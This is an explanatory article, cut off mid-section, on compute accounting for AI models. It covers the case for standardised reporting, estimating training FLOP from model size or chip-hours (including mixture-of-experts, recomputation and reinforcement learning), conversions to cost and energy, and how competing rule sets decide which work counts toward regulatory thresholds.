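# Compute Accounting: Reporting the Computing Power Behind Major AI Models and Sharing What Was Learned

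## What compute accounting is and why it was proposed

Compute accounting is the practice of recording how much computing power ("compute") went into an AI model, or how much an AI company uses, in a form that others can compare. Compute is one of the main ingredients of modern AI, along with data and training methods. Because it is expensive, many large companies already keep internal records of it, but they have no generally accepted rules for turning those records into comparable figures.

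Suppose two companies each build a chatbot of about the same size. The first reports the compute of its final training run, the one that produced the model it sells. The second also counts its trial runs, a run that crashed halfway and some later fine-tuning, and reports a figure 50% higher. Both figures are honest, but a reader comparing them will wrongly conclude that the second company built the bigger model. Readers can seldom make even this comparison, because most leading companies publish no compute figures. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) shows a timeline of the leading models in which none of the figures come from the company that built the model.

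### Basic terms and a sense of scale

A modern AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them step by step to make the model better at a task. A language model is first trained to predict text, which it processes as tokens (words or parts of words). This stage, called pretraining, is usually the longest. In post-training, developers then shape the model's skills and behaviour by fine-tuning it on chosen examples or rewarding it for good answers. Inference means running the trained model to produce outputs, whether for customers or for the company's own engineers.

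A model's training compute is usually measured as the total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, that went into producing it. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, or operations per second, which measures a chip's speed. A chip that sustains 10^15 FLOP/s, roughly the peak speed of an Nvidia H100 in a common number format, performs 8.64 × 10^19 operations in a day (10^15 times 86,400 seconds).

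Companies often log their computing in GPU-hours instead. A GPU-hour is one AI chip reserved or running for an hour. GPU-hours are easy to read off a bill, but two companies that used the same number may have done very different amounts of arithmetic, because chips differ in speed and spend part of their time waiting for data.

Training totals are so large that writers give them as powers of ten, where each step in the exponent is a tenfold increase. In *Please Report Your Compute*, an opinion piece from the research institute Epoch AI, Sevilla and colleagues (2023) estimated that training took about 7 × 10^5 FLOP for the Perceptron, a neural network from 1958, and up to 3 × 10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-4. The difference is almost twenty orders of magnitude, and most of the growth is recent. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) estimated that the compute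 behind leading systems had grown by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years. The table gives three amounts that often come up in policy debates and how long 10,000 chips of the speed just described would take to reach each one. Real runs take longer, because no cluster keeps all its chips at peak speed.

| Training compute | 10,000 chips at full speed | Point of reference |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | Just under 3 hours | AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used less than this |
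| 10^25 FLOP | About 12 days | Line drawn in the EU's AI Act; in early 2024 three or four models were above it |
| 10^26 FLOP | About 116 days | Line drawn in a 2023 US executive order, since revoked; no model had reached it at the time |

The lower two rows are compute thresholds, amounts of training compute above which a law or policy applies to a model or its developer. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes such a threshold as a regulatory trigger. Lawmakers care about a model's capability, and they use training compute as a proxy for it to identify models that deserve a closer look. Compute is attractive for this purpose because a developer can work it out before a training run, when nobody can yet test the model's capabilities.

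Compute is a rough proxy for capability. AlphaFold 2 outperformed people at its narrow task with about a hundredth of GPT-4's compute, and Heim and colleagues use it to show that a compute threshold can miss a specialised model with dangerous abilities. They also point out that better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so a fixed threshold becomes outdated.

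### The call for a standard

*Compute Accounting Principles Can Help Reduce AI Risks*, published in Tech Policy Press in late 2022, was an early argument for common rules. Krystal Jackson, Karson Elmgren and Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) wrote it with Andrew Critch of the University of California, Berkeley. They noted that many large companies already logged compute by project, and that Amazon, Google and Microsoft gave their cloud customers tools to track their usage. But these systems used different methods, and sometimes even two divisions of the same company kept records that did not match.

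They contrasted this with money. A company with accounts at several banks can still combine all its income and spending in one set of books because it follows Generally Accepted Accounting Principles (GAAP), the US rulebook for financial reporting. Investors and lenders can then compare companies and have some reason to trust the result. Nobody could do the same with compute, which made it hard to audit a company's usage or study how compute relates to AI progress.

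Many financial accounting rules cover what to include and where to put it, such as whether a cost belongs to this year or should be spread over several. Compute accounting needs the same kind of rules, for example on whether a failed run belongs to the model that came after it or to no model at all. The analogy with financial accounting seems to me clearly right on this point, but the unit of measurement is more of a problem.

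Operations are a less uniform unit than dollars, because an operation on low-precision numbers is faster and less exact than one on high-precision numbers. Sevilla and colleagues therefore ask developers to state the number format along with the total. A commenter under Ritchie's post raised a similar objection, that an operation on an older Nvidia chip is not equivalent to one on the newest systems. Securities law and professional auditors also support GAAP, but a compute standard would start with neither.

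Financial accounts do not fill the gap in the meantime. In *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) say that Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing in October 2026 gave outsiders a first largely audited look at the finances of a leading AI company, but they complain that it omitted the contracts under which Anthropic buys computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A reader with those contracts would know what Anthropic had agreed to pay, but would still have to guess how many operations the money bought and for which models. Companies that buy AI services have a related difficulty because American accounting rules have no standard specific to AI. Their finance departments fit the spending into older guidance on software and research, as Crowe's *How To Account for AI Spend Under U.S. GAAP* (2026) explains.

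Jackson and colleagues had four uses in mind for a compute standard. One was to save companies work. A small firm could adopt a ready-made method instead of inventing one, and if cloud providers issued usage reports in a common format, a customer of two providers could add up the figures. The software available at the time often estimated compute instead of measuring it, or worked only with one vendor's products.

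Their environmental argument started from the fact that developers published figures for the final training run but usually omitted earlier runs and the source of the electricity. Consistent records would help researchers relate energy use to compute and to performance. Converting a FLOP total into a carbon figure also requires knowing the efficiency of the chips and the data centre, and the mix of power stations supplying them.

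The essay also argues that compute is scarce and that its distribution matters. If industry associations and researchers could see who has it, policymakers could judge whether universities and smaller firms need help getting access, which the US National AI Research Resource is meant to provide. The essay's last concern is the risks of scale. Larger models sometimes show abilities that smaller ones lacked entirely, so Jackson and colleagues wanted organisations to consider extra tests and safeguards as their systems grow, which works only if everyone measures size the same way.

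The CSET essay called for companies that already tracked their compute to develop a standard with three standards bodies: the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). The limited evidence suggests that little progress followed. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, February 2025) identified only one set of open guidelines, from the Frontier Model Forum, which is an association of AI companies and not a standards body. The paper warned that ambiguities in compute accounting left loopholes in laws that depend on compute figures. One of the three bodies may have taken up the work since then, but no compute accounting standard yet has a standing comparable to that of GAAP.

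### The scientific case for reporting

Sevilla and colleagues addressed researchers who write machine learning papers. Their article in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the main professional society for computer scientists, opened with a review of the papers that won awards or honourable mentions at three leading AI conferences in 2021. None of these papers stated its compute in unambiguous terms, such as a number of FLOP. One of the conferences, NeurIPS, encouraged authors to report compute, but typically required only a description of the hardware and training setup.

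They argued that this kind of description is not enough, mostly for reasons that apply in any experimental science. A laboratory that wants to repeat an experiment needs to know how much hardware and engineering effort it will take. Researchers who compare two models need to know whether the better one had a better design or just more compute. The study of scaling laws, which describe how performance improves as compute grows, requires compute and performance figures for many models. With enough data, forecasters might extend the trend and warn of new capabilities before they arrive. Such forecasts are the least secure use of the data, because a capability that appears suddenly is by definition one that the earlier trend did not show.

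Sevilla and colleagues were fairly forgiving of researchers who did not report compute, because few standard tools existed for measuring it. When they tried profilers, programs that measure what a computer does as it runs, the results were sometimes too high or too low. They wanted the makers of PyTorch, TensorFlow and Jax, the software in which most researchers build models, to add automatic counting. Until then, they recommended reporting an estimate, in FLOP, of the compute used in the final training run. They conceded that including earlier experiments would be more rigorous but harder.

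By late 2026, much the same argument had moved from scientific papers to public debate. Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler (2026) divide the sources of AI progress into compute and know-how in *AI leaders say they want transparency*, written for the statistics site Our World in Data. By know-how they mean better algorithms and better use of the same chips. Compute is physically limited because chip factories, power plants and grid connections take years to build, while know-how has no such bottleneck. If compute has driven most of the recent progress, shortages could slow it down. If know-how has driven most of it, capabilities could keep jumping and governments would have little time to react. They argue that the companies could quickly answer part of the question of which has mattered more, because they already have the numbers.

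Published compute figures help separate the effect of compute from that of know-how only if the counting rule stays fixed. A company might report 2 × 10^25 FLOP for last year's model and 8 × 10^25 for this year's, an apparent fourfold increase. If the newer figure includes 3 × 10^25 FLOP of experiments and the older one includes none, the final run grew only two and a half times, from 2 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. An analyst who relies on the fourfold figure will credit too much of the improvement to compute and too little to know-how, which is the error that publication was supposed to prevent.

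### Who the figure is for, and what it describes

In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) ask what companies should publish about AI, for whom, and which decisions it might inform. These questions matter for compute figures, for example, because different people want the figures for different purposes.

The public, and the journalists and independent researchers who inform them, mainly want to follow the trend, so a rounded total would be enough. Outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of thirty or more, so even a figure with one significant digit would be a large improvement, as long as it is public and calculated the same way for every model.

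A regulator only needs to know whether a model is above the threshold. Rounding could decide the answer for a model near the threshold, and the company has a motive to count low. Casper and colleagues therefore want rules that are hard to game and that work the same way across companies and jurisdictions. They also want to avoid discouraging safety work, which could happen if compute spent on making a model safer pushed it over a threshold. Regulators can use a confidential figure, so companies can calculate their compute for them, as Ritchie says they must, without the public seeing it.

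For developers planning a similar model, a compute total is less useful than a record of which chips the team used and for how long, what failed, and how much compute went to experiments before the final run. Such a record can help them avoid expensive mistakes. It can also help competitors, so a company willing to publish a total may still refuse to publish the record.

Compute accounts can also cover a whole company instead of a single model. A model's account is a total in FLOP that is final once training ends, while a company's account shows how its chips were used over a period of time. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log all their compute in GPU-hours and publish how it was divided among uses, perhaps every two weeks. In their made-up example, research to make AI more capable takes 64% of the compute and serving customers takes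 19%. Most of the rest is split among other research, misuse monitoring and idle chips. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants outside auditors to check such reports.

Company-wide compute accounting is still largely a proposal, though Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, offers a first real case, a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute. Company-wide accounts and totals for individual models can't replace each other. An experiment that informs five later models has no obvious place in the total for any one of them, but it fits easily into a company's research share. If a company reported only that two thirds of its chips went to research, a regulator still wouldn't know whether any single model had passed 10^26 FLOP.

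## How to calculate the compute of one training run

Two calculations can show whether a single model's training compute has passed a threshold such as 10^26 FLOP. One uses the size of the model and the amount of text it processed during training, and the other uses the number of chips and how long they ran. A developer usually has the records for both, and comparing the results helps catch mistakes.

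### From the model's size and its data

Nearly all the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication. To process one token, the model multiplies incoming numbers by its parameters and adds up the products, so each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. A model with N parameters therefore performs about 2N operations per token in the forward pass, the computation that produces a prediction.

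During training, the program compares the prediction with the token that really came next and works back through the model to find out how each parameter should change. This backward pass costs about 4N operations, because each layer now needs two multiplications of the same size as the one in the forward pass. One shows how the error depends on the layer's parameters. The other shows how it depends on the layer's inputs, which the layer before needs for its own calculation. Together the two passes cost 6N operations per token, and for D training tokens the total is:

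C ≈ 6 × N × D

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) sets out the standard estimate of training compute, C ≈ 6ND, where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 1 billion parameters that trains on 20 billion tokens needs about 6 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^10 = 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. D counts every token the model processes, so text it reads twice counts twice.

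The formula omits operations that involve no parameters. Most of these belong to attention, the step in which the model compares each token with earlier ones in the same text. Attention takes more compute per token as the text gets longer. Kaplan and colleagues left it out because they mostly trained on 1,024-token passages, where it was small. By their count, attention adds a fraction of roughly (text length) / (12 × width), where the width is how many numbers the model uses to represent a token. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has a width of 16,384, attention adds about 4% for texts of 8,192 tokens and 67% for texts of 131,072.

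A fuller count can still depend on conventions. For the same Llama model, NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 405B 25.02 (DGXC Benchmarking)* (2025) gives 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP per 8,192-token sequence, which is 9% above 6N. NVIDIA's formula assumes that each token is compared with the whole sequence, although a language model compares it only with earlier tokens, on average half of the sequence. The formula also uses 16 groups for one part of the attention step instead of the 8 listed in Meta's description, which adds about 1% to the total.

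The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5%, so a developer could ignore attention in this model under the 4% count but not under the 9% count.

Long texts usually add less than 67% to the compute of a whole run, because developers tend to leave them until late in training. Meta used about 800 billion tokens to increase the length of Llama's training texts in stages from 8,192 tokens to 128K (131,072). Even if all those tokens had come from full-length texts, the extra attention computation would have added only about 3% to the run's total.

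A smaller disagreement is over whether to count embeddings, the tables that link each token in the vocabulary to a list of numbers. Looking up a row takes almost no arithmetic, but turning the model's final result into a score for every possible next token takes a full matrix multiplication. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out of N, while DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study included them.

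In Llama 3.1 405B, one vocabulary table holds 2.1 billion parameters, about 0.5% of the model. A tiny model with two layers and a width of 128, one of the shapes Kaplan and colleagues trained, had about 6.4 million parameters in its vocabulary table and 0.4 million in the rest of the model. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) writes out the attention and vocabulary terms and shows that both shrink relative to 2N as models grow, if the text length and vocabulary stay the same.

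The factor of 6 is less dependable outside text models. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) applied 6ND unchanged to models that match images with captions, and a standard method for predicting the best model size then failed, though it worked for ordinary language models.

### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, N has to be the number of active parameters. Such a model keeps many of its parameters in separate blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, so the other experts add no compute for that token.

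Beam, an open-weight model from Reflection AI, has 501.3 billion parameters but uses only 23.4 billion for each token. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 23.8 trillion pretraining tokens, so the total is 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 501.3 billion parameters would give 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 21 times too high and above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

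The same mistake is possible with Trinity Large, which has 13 billion active parameters out of 400 billion. *ÜberWeb* (2026) correctly lists its training compute as 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, while using the full parameter count would give about 4 × 10^25. Software can make this mistake unnoticed. The tool in *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI computing systems, uses the total parameter count when the active count is missing.

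### From the chips and the time they ran

The hardware method needs no knowledge of the model's design:

C = number of chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

The peak speed comes from the manufacturer. Utilisation is the share of that speed used for operations the model needs. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

Developers usually calculate utilisation from training speed. They multiply the tokens processed per second by the operations per token, then divide by the peak speed. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) defines model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) this way. Meta's first 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, for example, processed about 380 tokens per second on each Nvidia A100 chip. At 6N operations per token, that is 1.48 × 10^14 FLOP/s, or 47.5% of the A100's peak of 3.12 × 10^14. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts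 for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) gives 49.5% for the same run because its formula includes attention.

The two methods are not independent if the developer used 6N to calculate utilisation, because multiplying that utilisation by the number of chips, training time and peak speed gives 6ND again. An independent check needs a utilisation figure from another source, such as the counters built into the chips. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes how to estimate utilisation from the activity of a chip's matrix units and its clock speed, without information about which model is running.

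A utilisation percentage is also hard to interpret unless the developer states the peak it was calculated from. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering training data, reports a measured speed of 558 trillion operations per second on each H100. It describes this as 56% of Nvidia's stated peak of 989 trillion, or 70% of the 794.5 trillion that an engineering handbook gives as achievable in practice.

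The number format can make a larger difference, since chips are faster at low precision. An H100 has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion for 8-bit numbers. An analyst who knows only the GPU-hours and assumes 40% utilisation will therefore get an estimate twice as high with the 8-bit peak as with the 16-bit peak.

NVIDIA timed the 405-billion-parameter Llama design training on 576 H100s in 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic. One training step took 17.5 seconds in 16-bit and 11.0 seconds in 8-bit. The 8-bit run was about 1.6 times as fast, but its peak was twice as high, so its utilisation was lower, at 44% against 55%. An analyst who combined the 44% with the 16-bit peak would count only half of the operations. Many runs also mix formats, so neither peak is quite right for them.

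The format affects only this conversion from time to operations. The formula 6ND gives the same number of operations in either format, and the Frontier Model Forum recommends counting every operation equally, whatever its precision.

### Llama 3.1 405B, calculated both ways

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B to try both methods. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) states that the model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The first method gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the total Meta reports.

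For the second method, Meta's model description on Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page lists 30.84 million H100 hours for the 405B version. At the 16-bit peak, the chips could have performed 30.84 million × 3,600 × 989 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10^26 operations in that time. Dividing 3.8 × 10^25 by this figure implies a utilisation of 34.5%.

Meta reports a higher utilisation, between 38% and 43% depending on the stage of training, with 41% for the setup of 16,384 chips and 8,192-token texts. Part of the gap comes from interruptions, because Meta's percentages cover only the time when training is running, while the GPU-hours probably also include the time lost to restarts. Meta reports that effective training took up more than 90% of the total time. At 90%, a utilisation of 41% would fall to about 37%.

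Several things could explain the rest. If Meta's speed measurements count attention, the total of 3.8 × 10^25 should count it too, which would raise the implied utilisation to 36–38%. The 800 billion long-text tokens also seem to be additional to the 15.6 trillion, which would add 5% to the operations. Some of the GPU-hours may have gone to post-training. Any one of these would close most of the gap, but we cannot tell from the published figures which did.

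We can make the same comparison for Beam, which Reflection AI pretrained on 6,144 chips over 21.9 days. That period includes 1.7 days when the cluster was doing other work.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | Beam (pretraining) |
|---|---|---|
| Total from 6ND | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| GPU-hours | 30.8 million | 3.2 million |
| Peak per chip (16-bit) | 989 trillion FLOP/s | 2,250 trillion FLOP/s |
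| Total if all chips ran at peak | 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP | 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Implied utilisation | 34.5% | 13% |
| Reported utilisation while training | 38–43% | 18% on average, 21% at steady speed |
| Reported share of time spent productively | Over 90% | 77% |

Multiplying Beam's peak total by its average utilisation and its productive time gives 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about 8% above the result from 6ND. Using the steady utilisation of 21% and ignoring the lost time would give 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP, 64% above the 6ND result. The choice between average and steady utilisation matters a good deal here because the run had 103 restarts, and training speed took most of an hour to recover after a typical one.

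### Recomputation

Chips may perform more operations than the model strictly needs. The backward pass reuses intermediate results from the forward pass, and in a large model these can take up more memory than the chips have. A common solution is to discard most of them and recalculate them when the backward pass needs them. The extra operations do not make the model more capable.

If the program recomputes everything, it runs the forward pass twice. Each token then requires 2N + 2N + 4N = 8N operations, a third more than 6N. For a run that a developer declares at 10^25 FLOP, the chips would have performed about 1.33 × 10^25. Some formulas for training time have an 8 instead of a 6, usually because they include this extra pass.

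*Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues, 2022) measured how recomputation affected the running time of one layer of a 22-billion-parameter model. Without recomputation, the forward pass took 7.7 milliseconds and the backward pass took 11.9. Full recomputation increased the backward pass to 19.5 milliseconds. The extra 7.6 milliseconds is almost exactly the time of one forward pass.

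They then recomputed only the parts of attention that take up a lot of memory but need little arithmetic. This added 2.7% to the operations for a model the size of GPT-3 and 1.6% for one with 530 billion parameters. *Cosmos 3* (2026), which describes a model for physical AI, also reports that full recomputation adds roughly 33%. Its training avoids much of this by storing the results that would take the most arithmetic to recompute per byte of memory.

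Recomputation can explain a 50% gap, where a run declared at 10^25 FLOP took 1.5 × 10^25, only in combination with other omissions. Suppose the developer also left out attention, which would add 9%, and the chips recompute it along with everything else. The total is then 1.33 × 1.09 ≈ 1.45 times the declared figure. If the team also repeated 3% of the training steps after crashes, the total rises to about 1.5 times.

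Engineers distinguish two kinds of utilisation. Model utilisation includes only the operations the model needs, while hardware utilisation includes every operation the chips perform. Korthikanti and colleagues reached a model utilisation of 42.1% for a 530-billion-parameter model with full recomputation, which corresponds to a hardware utilisation of about 56%. Using 56% in the hardware method would give a total that includes recomputation, as would using chip counters. The Frontier Model Forum says reported totals should exclude recomputation, while Casper and colleagues say they should include it.

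### Reinforcement learning

The formula 6ND works when a model trains on every token it processes. In reinforcement learning, the model first has to write its own training material. It produces many trial outputs, a program or another model scores them, and training then makes successful behaviour more likely. Generating a token requires only a forward pass, which costs 2N operations, as *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022) explains. Many outputs never reach the training step at all. The calculation therefore needs two token counts:

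C ≈ 2N × tokens generated + 6N × tokens trained on

For example, a model with 100 billion parameters that generates 1 trillion tokens and trains on 200 billion of them uses 2 × 10^23 FLOP for generation and 1.2 × 10^23 for training, a total of 3.2 × 10^23. If the developer applied 6ND to only the 200 billion training tokens, they would get less than half the true total, and if they applied it to all 1 trillion tokens, they would get nearly twice the true total.

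The problem also affects fine-tuning on selected outputs. For part of Llama's post-training, Meta typically sampled 10 to 30 outputs per prompt and used a separate reward model to pick the best one. With 20 outputs of equal length, generation takes 40N operations for every token in the chosen output, and training on that output once takes another 6N per token. The usual formula would count only 13% of these operations. If the reward model is as large as the main model, scoring the outputs adds about another 40N.

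These amounts are no longer small. Reflection AI used about 10,500 chips for around four weeks in its main reinforcement learning campaign. If all of them ran throughout, that is about 7 million GPU-hours, more than twice as many as Beam's pretraining. For each chip training the model, between 3.9 and 5.4 were generating outputs. The training chips also used full recomputation, so they performed about 8N operations per token instead of 6N. A separate judge model reviewed some of the outputs, and the formula above does not count its operations.

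Converting those GPU-hours into operations is difficult because generation uses chips much less efficiently than pretraining. A model generates an answer one token at a time, and the chip fetches the parameters from memory at every step. Serving many requests together helps, but only up to a point. *An Efficient vLLM-Based Inference Pipeline for Unified Audio Understanding and Generation* (2026) reports that careful batching raised one audio model's utilization from about 0.1% of an H100's peak to 10%. Reading a prompt is much more efficient because the model can process all the prompt's tokens at once. Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM reached 76% of its chips' peak when reading prompts.

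At peak speed, the chips in Beam's reinforcement learning campaign could have performed about 5.7 × 10^25 operations. If their average utilisation was just under 6%, the campaign used as much compute as pretraining, which took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. At 3% it used about half as much, and at 12% about twice as much. All of these utilisation values are plausible, so we cannot tell from the GPU-hours alone which stage used more compute. A developer can avoid most of this uncertainty by logging generated tokens and training tokens separately.

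### Money and electricity

GPU-hours are easier than FLOP to convert into money:

Cost = GPU-hours × price per GPU-hour

At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, Llama 3.1 405B's 30.84 million GPU-hours would cost about $62 million. The real price depends on the contract, and a company that owns its chips has to work out an hourly cost by spreading the purchase price over their useful life. Utilisation affects the cost by changing how many hours a run takes, so a team that doubles its utilisation can train the same model for half the money.

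Electricity needs one more factor:

Kilowatt-hours = GPU-hours × kilowatts per GPU × data-centre overhead

The overhead covers cooling and losses in power distribution. *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical range of 1.2 to 1.7. Meta lists 700 watts per H100, so the Llama run used about 21.6 million kilowatt-hours for the chips alone, and between 26 and 37 million with the overhead.

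The 700 watts are a maximum rating, and real consumption varies with the workload. The figure also leaves out other parts of the servers. Meta acknowledged both limits for Llama 2, in a passage quoted in a reply to the Hugging Face question *What is the methodology used to measure the carbon footprint*.

Carbon emissions are calculated by multiplying the electricity used by the local grid's emissions per kilowatt-hour. Wang and colleagues estimated 8,176 tonnes of CO2 for Llama 3.1 405B, close to the 8,930 tonnes that Meta disclosed. Their estimate for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 was less accurate, at 1,010 tonnes against a disclosed 1,900. They also tested their method on 292 models with published emissions and, after removing outliers, came within a factor of two for about 74% of them.

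An energy estimate is weaker when it starts from FLOP instead of GPU-hours. In Wang and colleagues' general formula, utilisation appears once in the power term and once in the time term and cancels out, which amounts to assuming that a chip at 20% of its peak speed draws 20% of its rated power. But *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* points out that a chip waiting for data from memory can stay busy while its utilisation falls. A developer with GPU-hours and a power meter should use those to estimate energy.

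### Choosing a method

The best method depends mainly on which records exist. The Frontier Model Forum considers the formula based on the model's design more precise and often preferable, and the Llama and Beam figures support this for pretraining. Parameter and token counts are usually exact, while a utilisation figure may cover only the hours when the run was going well. Epoch AI's page on *Please Report Your Compute* points people without their own tools to an interactive calculator.

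| Available record | Calculation | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and training tokens | 6ND, with active parameters only | A few percent from attention in texts of ordinary length, but a factor of 20 or more if someone uses total parameters for a mixture-of-experts model |
| GPU-hours and utilisation | Chips × time × peak × utilisation | About 10–65% in the Llama and Beam examples if the utilisation ignores lost time; a factor of two from the wrong number format |
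| GPU-hours only | Chips × time × peak | Always too high: about 3 times for Llama and 8 times for Beam |
| Reinforcement learning logs | 2N per generated token plus 6N per training token | Large if the logs omit discarded outputs or the models that score them |

The third calculation can still show that a model did not pass a legal threshold. A cloud provider may know how many chips a customer rented but not what the customer did with them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) notes that the customer's total usage is an upper bound for any single job. If that total is below the threshold, no model the customer trained there can have passed it on that provider's chips alone. A total above the threshold does not show that a model passed it. Llama's GPU-hours at full speed come to 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, above the 10^26 threshold, although the model needed only 3.8 × 10^25.

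A developer with both kinds of records can calculate the implied utilisation, as in the Llama example, and check whether it is believable. Utilisation in the pretraining runs described here ranges from 13% to about 56%. A result of 80% would suggest that some GPU-hours are missing, or that the team trained in 8-bit arithmetic and divided by the 16-bit peak. If the result were 2%, the hours would probably include a lot of work besides training this model.

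## Which work belongs in the count

The formulas above give the compute of one piece of work, such as a pretraining run or a round of reinforcement learning. To get a model's total, a developer also has to decide which pieces to add up, and the published rules differ on this.

Three sets of rules matter most. The Frontier Model Forum's 2024 brief gives the view of companies that build the largest models. Casper and colleagues proposed seven principles in 2025 and considered how a developer might exploit each rule. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the EU's AI Act. The Commission bases its enforcement on them, but they are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

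The Forum wants to count the operations that make a model more capable. Casper and colleagues want to count everything the developer used to produce the final system, except free open resources and work done only for safety. The Commission's totals come out at about the Forum's level. Its general rule sounds closer to Casper and colleagues' approach, since it covers all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, but a list of exceptions lowers the totals.

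The revised version of Casper and colleagues' paper compares their principles with the European Commission's draft guidelines, which by their account counted the training of teacher models. The final text of 18 July 2025 leaves that training out, so the comparison is out of date on the item that involves the most compute. The July 2025 text still seems to be current, since the Commission's page listed only that version in May 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines to 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another, but it describes the same basic criterion, and the second date looks like a typo for 2025.

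### One project under three sets of rules

Suppose a company has built a language model and kept good records. The table lists the work in units of 10^25 FLOP and shows how much of it each set of rules would count.

| Work | Amount | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
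| Generating synthetic data, not published | 0.5 | Not mentioned | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Training a teacher model | 8 | Not mentioned | 8 | 0 |
| A discarded branch | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 (by inference) |
| Recomputation | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Filtering harmful material from the data | 0.1 | Not mentioned | 0 | 0 (by inference) |
| **Total** | **19.1** | **7** | **19** | **7.5** |

The Forum's total of 7 assumes that anything its brief does not mention is excluded. If the company counted the synthetic data anyway, its total would be 7.5.

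A threshold of 10^26 FLOP is 10 units in this table. The model is below it under the Forum's and the Commission's rules, but at nearly twice the threshold under Casper and colleagues' rules. It is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP whichever rules the company uses. A project a tenth of the size would total either 7.5 × 10^24 or 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, so the choice of rules would determine whether it exceeded the EU threshold.

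The teacher accounts for 8 of the 11.5 units between Casper and colleagues' total and the Commission's. Without the teacher, Casper and colleagues' total would still be 11, so the smaller items can also determine which side of the threshold a model falls on.

### Recomputation and discarded branches

The Forum leaves out recomputation because it adds nothing to the model's capability, and the Commission also leaves it out. Casper and colleagues count it because the chips do perform the work. For the same reason, they count multiplications by zero, which are common when a training method randomly switches off parts of the model. They worry that every exclusion gives developers a way to avoid reporting compute they would rather not disclose.

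The Forum has the better argument if the total is meant to indicate capability. If everything were counted, two companies could train identical models on identical data, and the one whose chips had less memory would report up to a third more compute. Counting everything would make the total easier to compare with the chips' logs, though.

The exclusion is also ambiguous in practice, because the Commission lets developers calculate compute from chip time and "GPU utilisation" without specifying whether this means model or hardware utilisation. A company that used hardware utilisation would count the recomputation and report 9 units instead of 7.5.

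It is harder to decide whether to count discarded branches, which are versions of the model that the team develops for a while and then drops. The Forum excludes them because nothing from them goes explicitly into the final model. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) agree in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. They compare such experiments to earlier published research, which also helps developers but nobody adds to a new model's total. Casper and colleagues reply that a developer could use this exclusion to hide a substantial part of a project.

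The Commission excludes compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", and gives exploratory research and failed synthetic data experiments as examples. It does not mention discarded branches by name, but a branch from which the team learned what not to do fits the description well.

It fits less well if the team trained several branches to keep the best one. The Commission reasons that a developer who generates 100 synthetic samples and keeps 10 must count all 100, because it needed all of them to find the 10. The same reasoning could apply to a team that trains three branches and keeps one. If the Commission took that view, the invented project's total would rise to 9.5 × 10^25, just under the 10^26 threshold.

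### Synthetic data and reinforcement learning

Synthetic data is training material generated by a model. Recital 111 of the AI Act, part of the law's explanatory preamble, lists generating it among the activities that count towards a model's total. The Commission therefore includes the forward passes that produce the data, unless the data is public. Casper and colleagues also count the creation and selection of data. A developer that bought the outputs from another company would not know how many operations were used to produce them, so Casper and colleagues would let it estimate the number from what it paid and the market price of compute.

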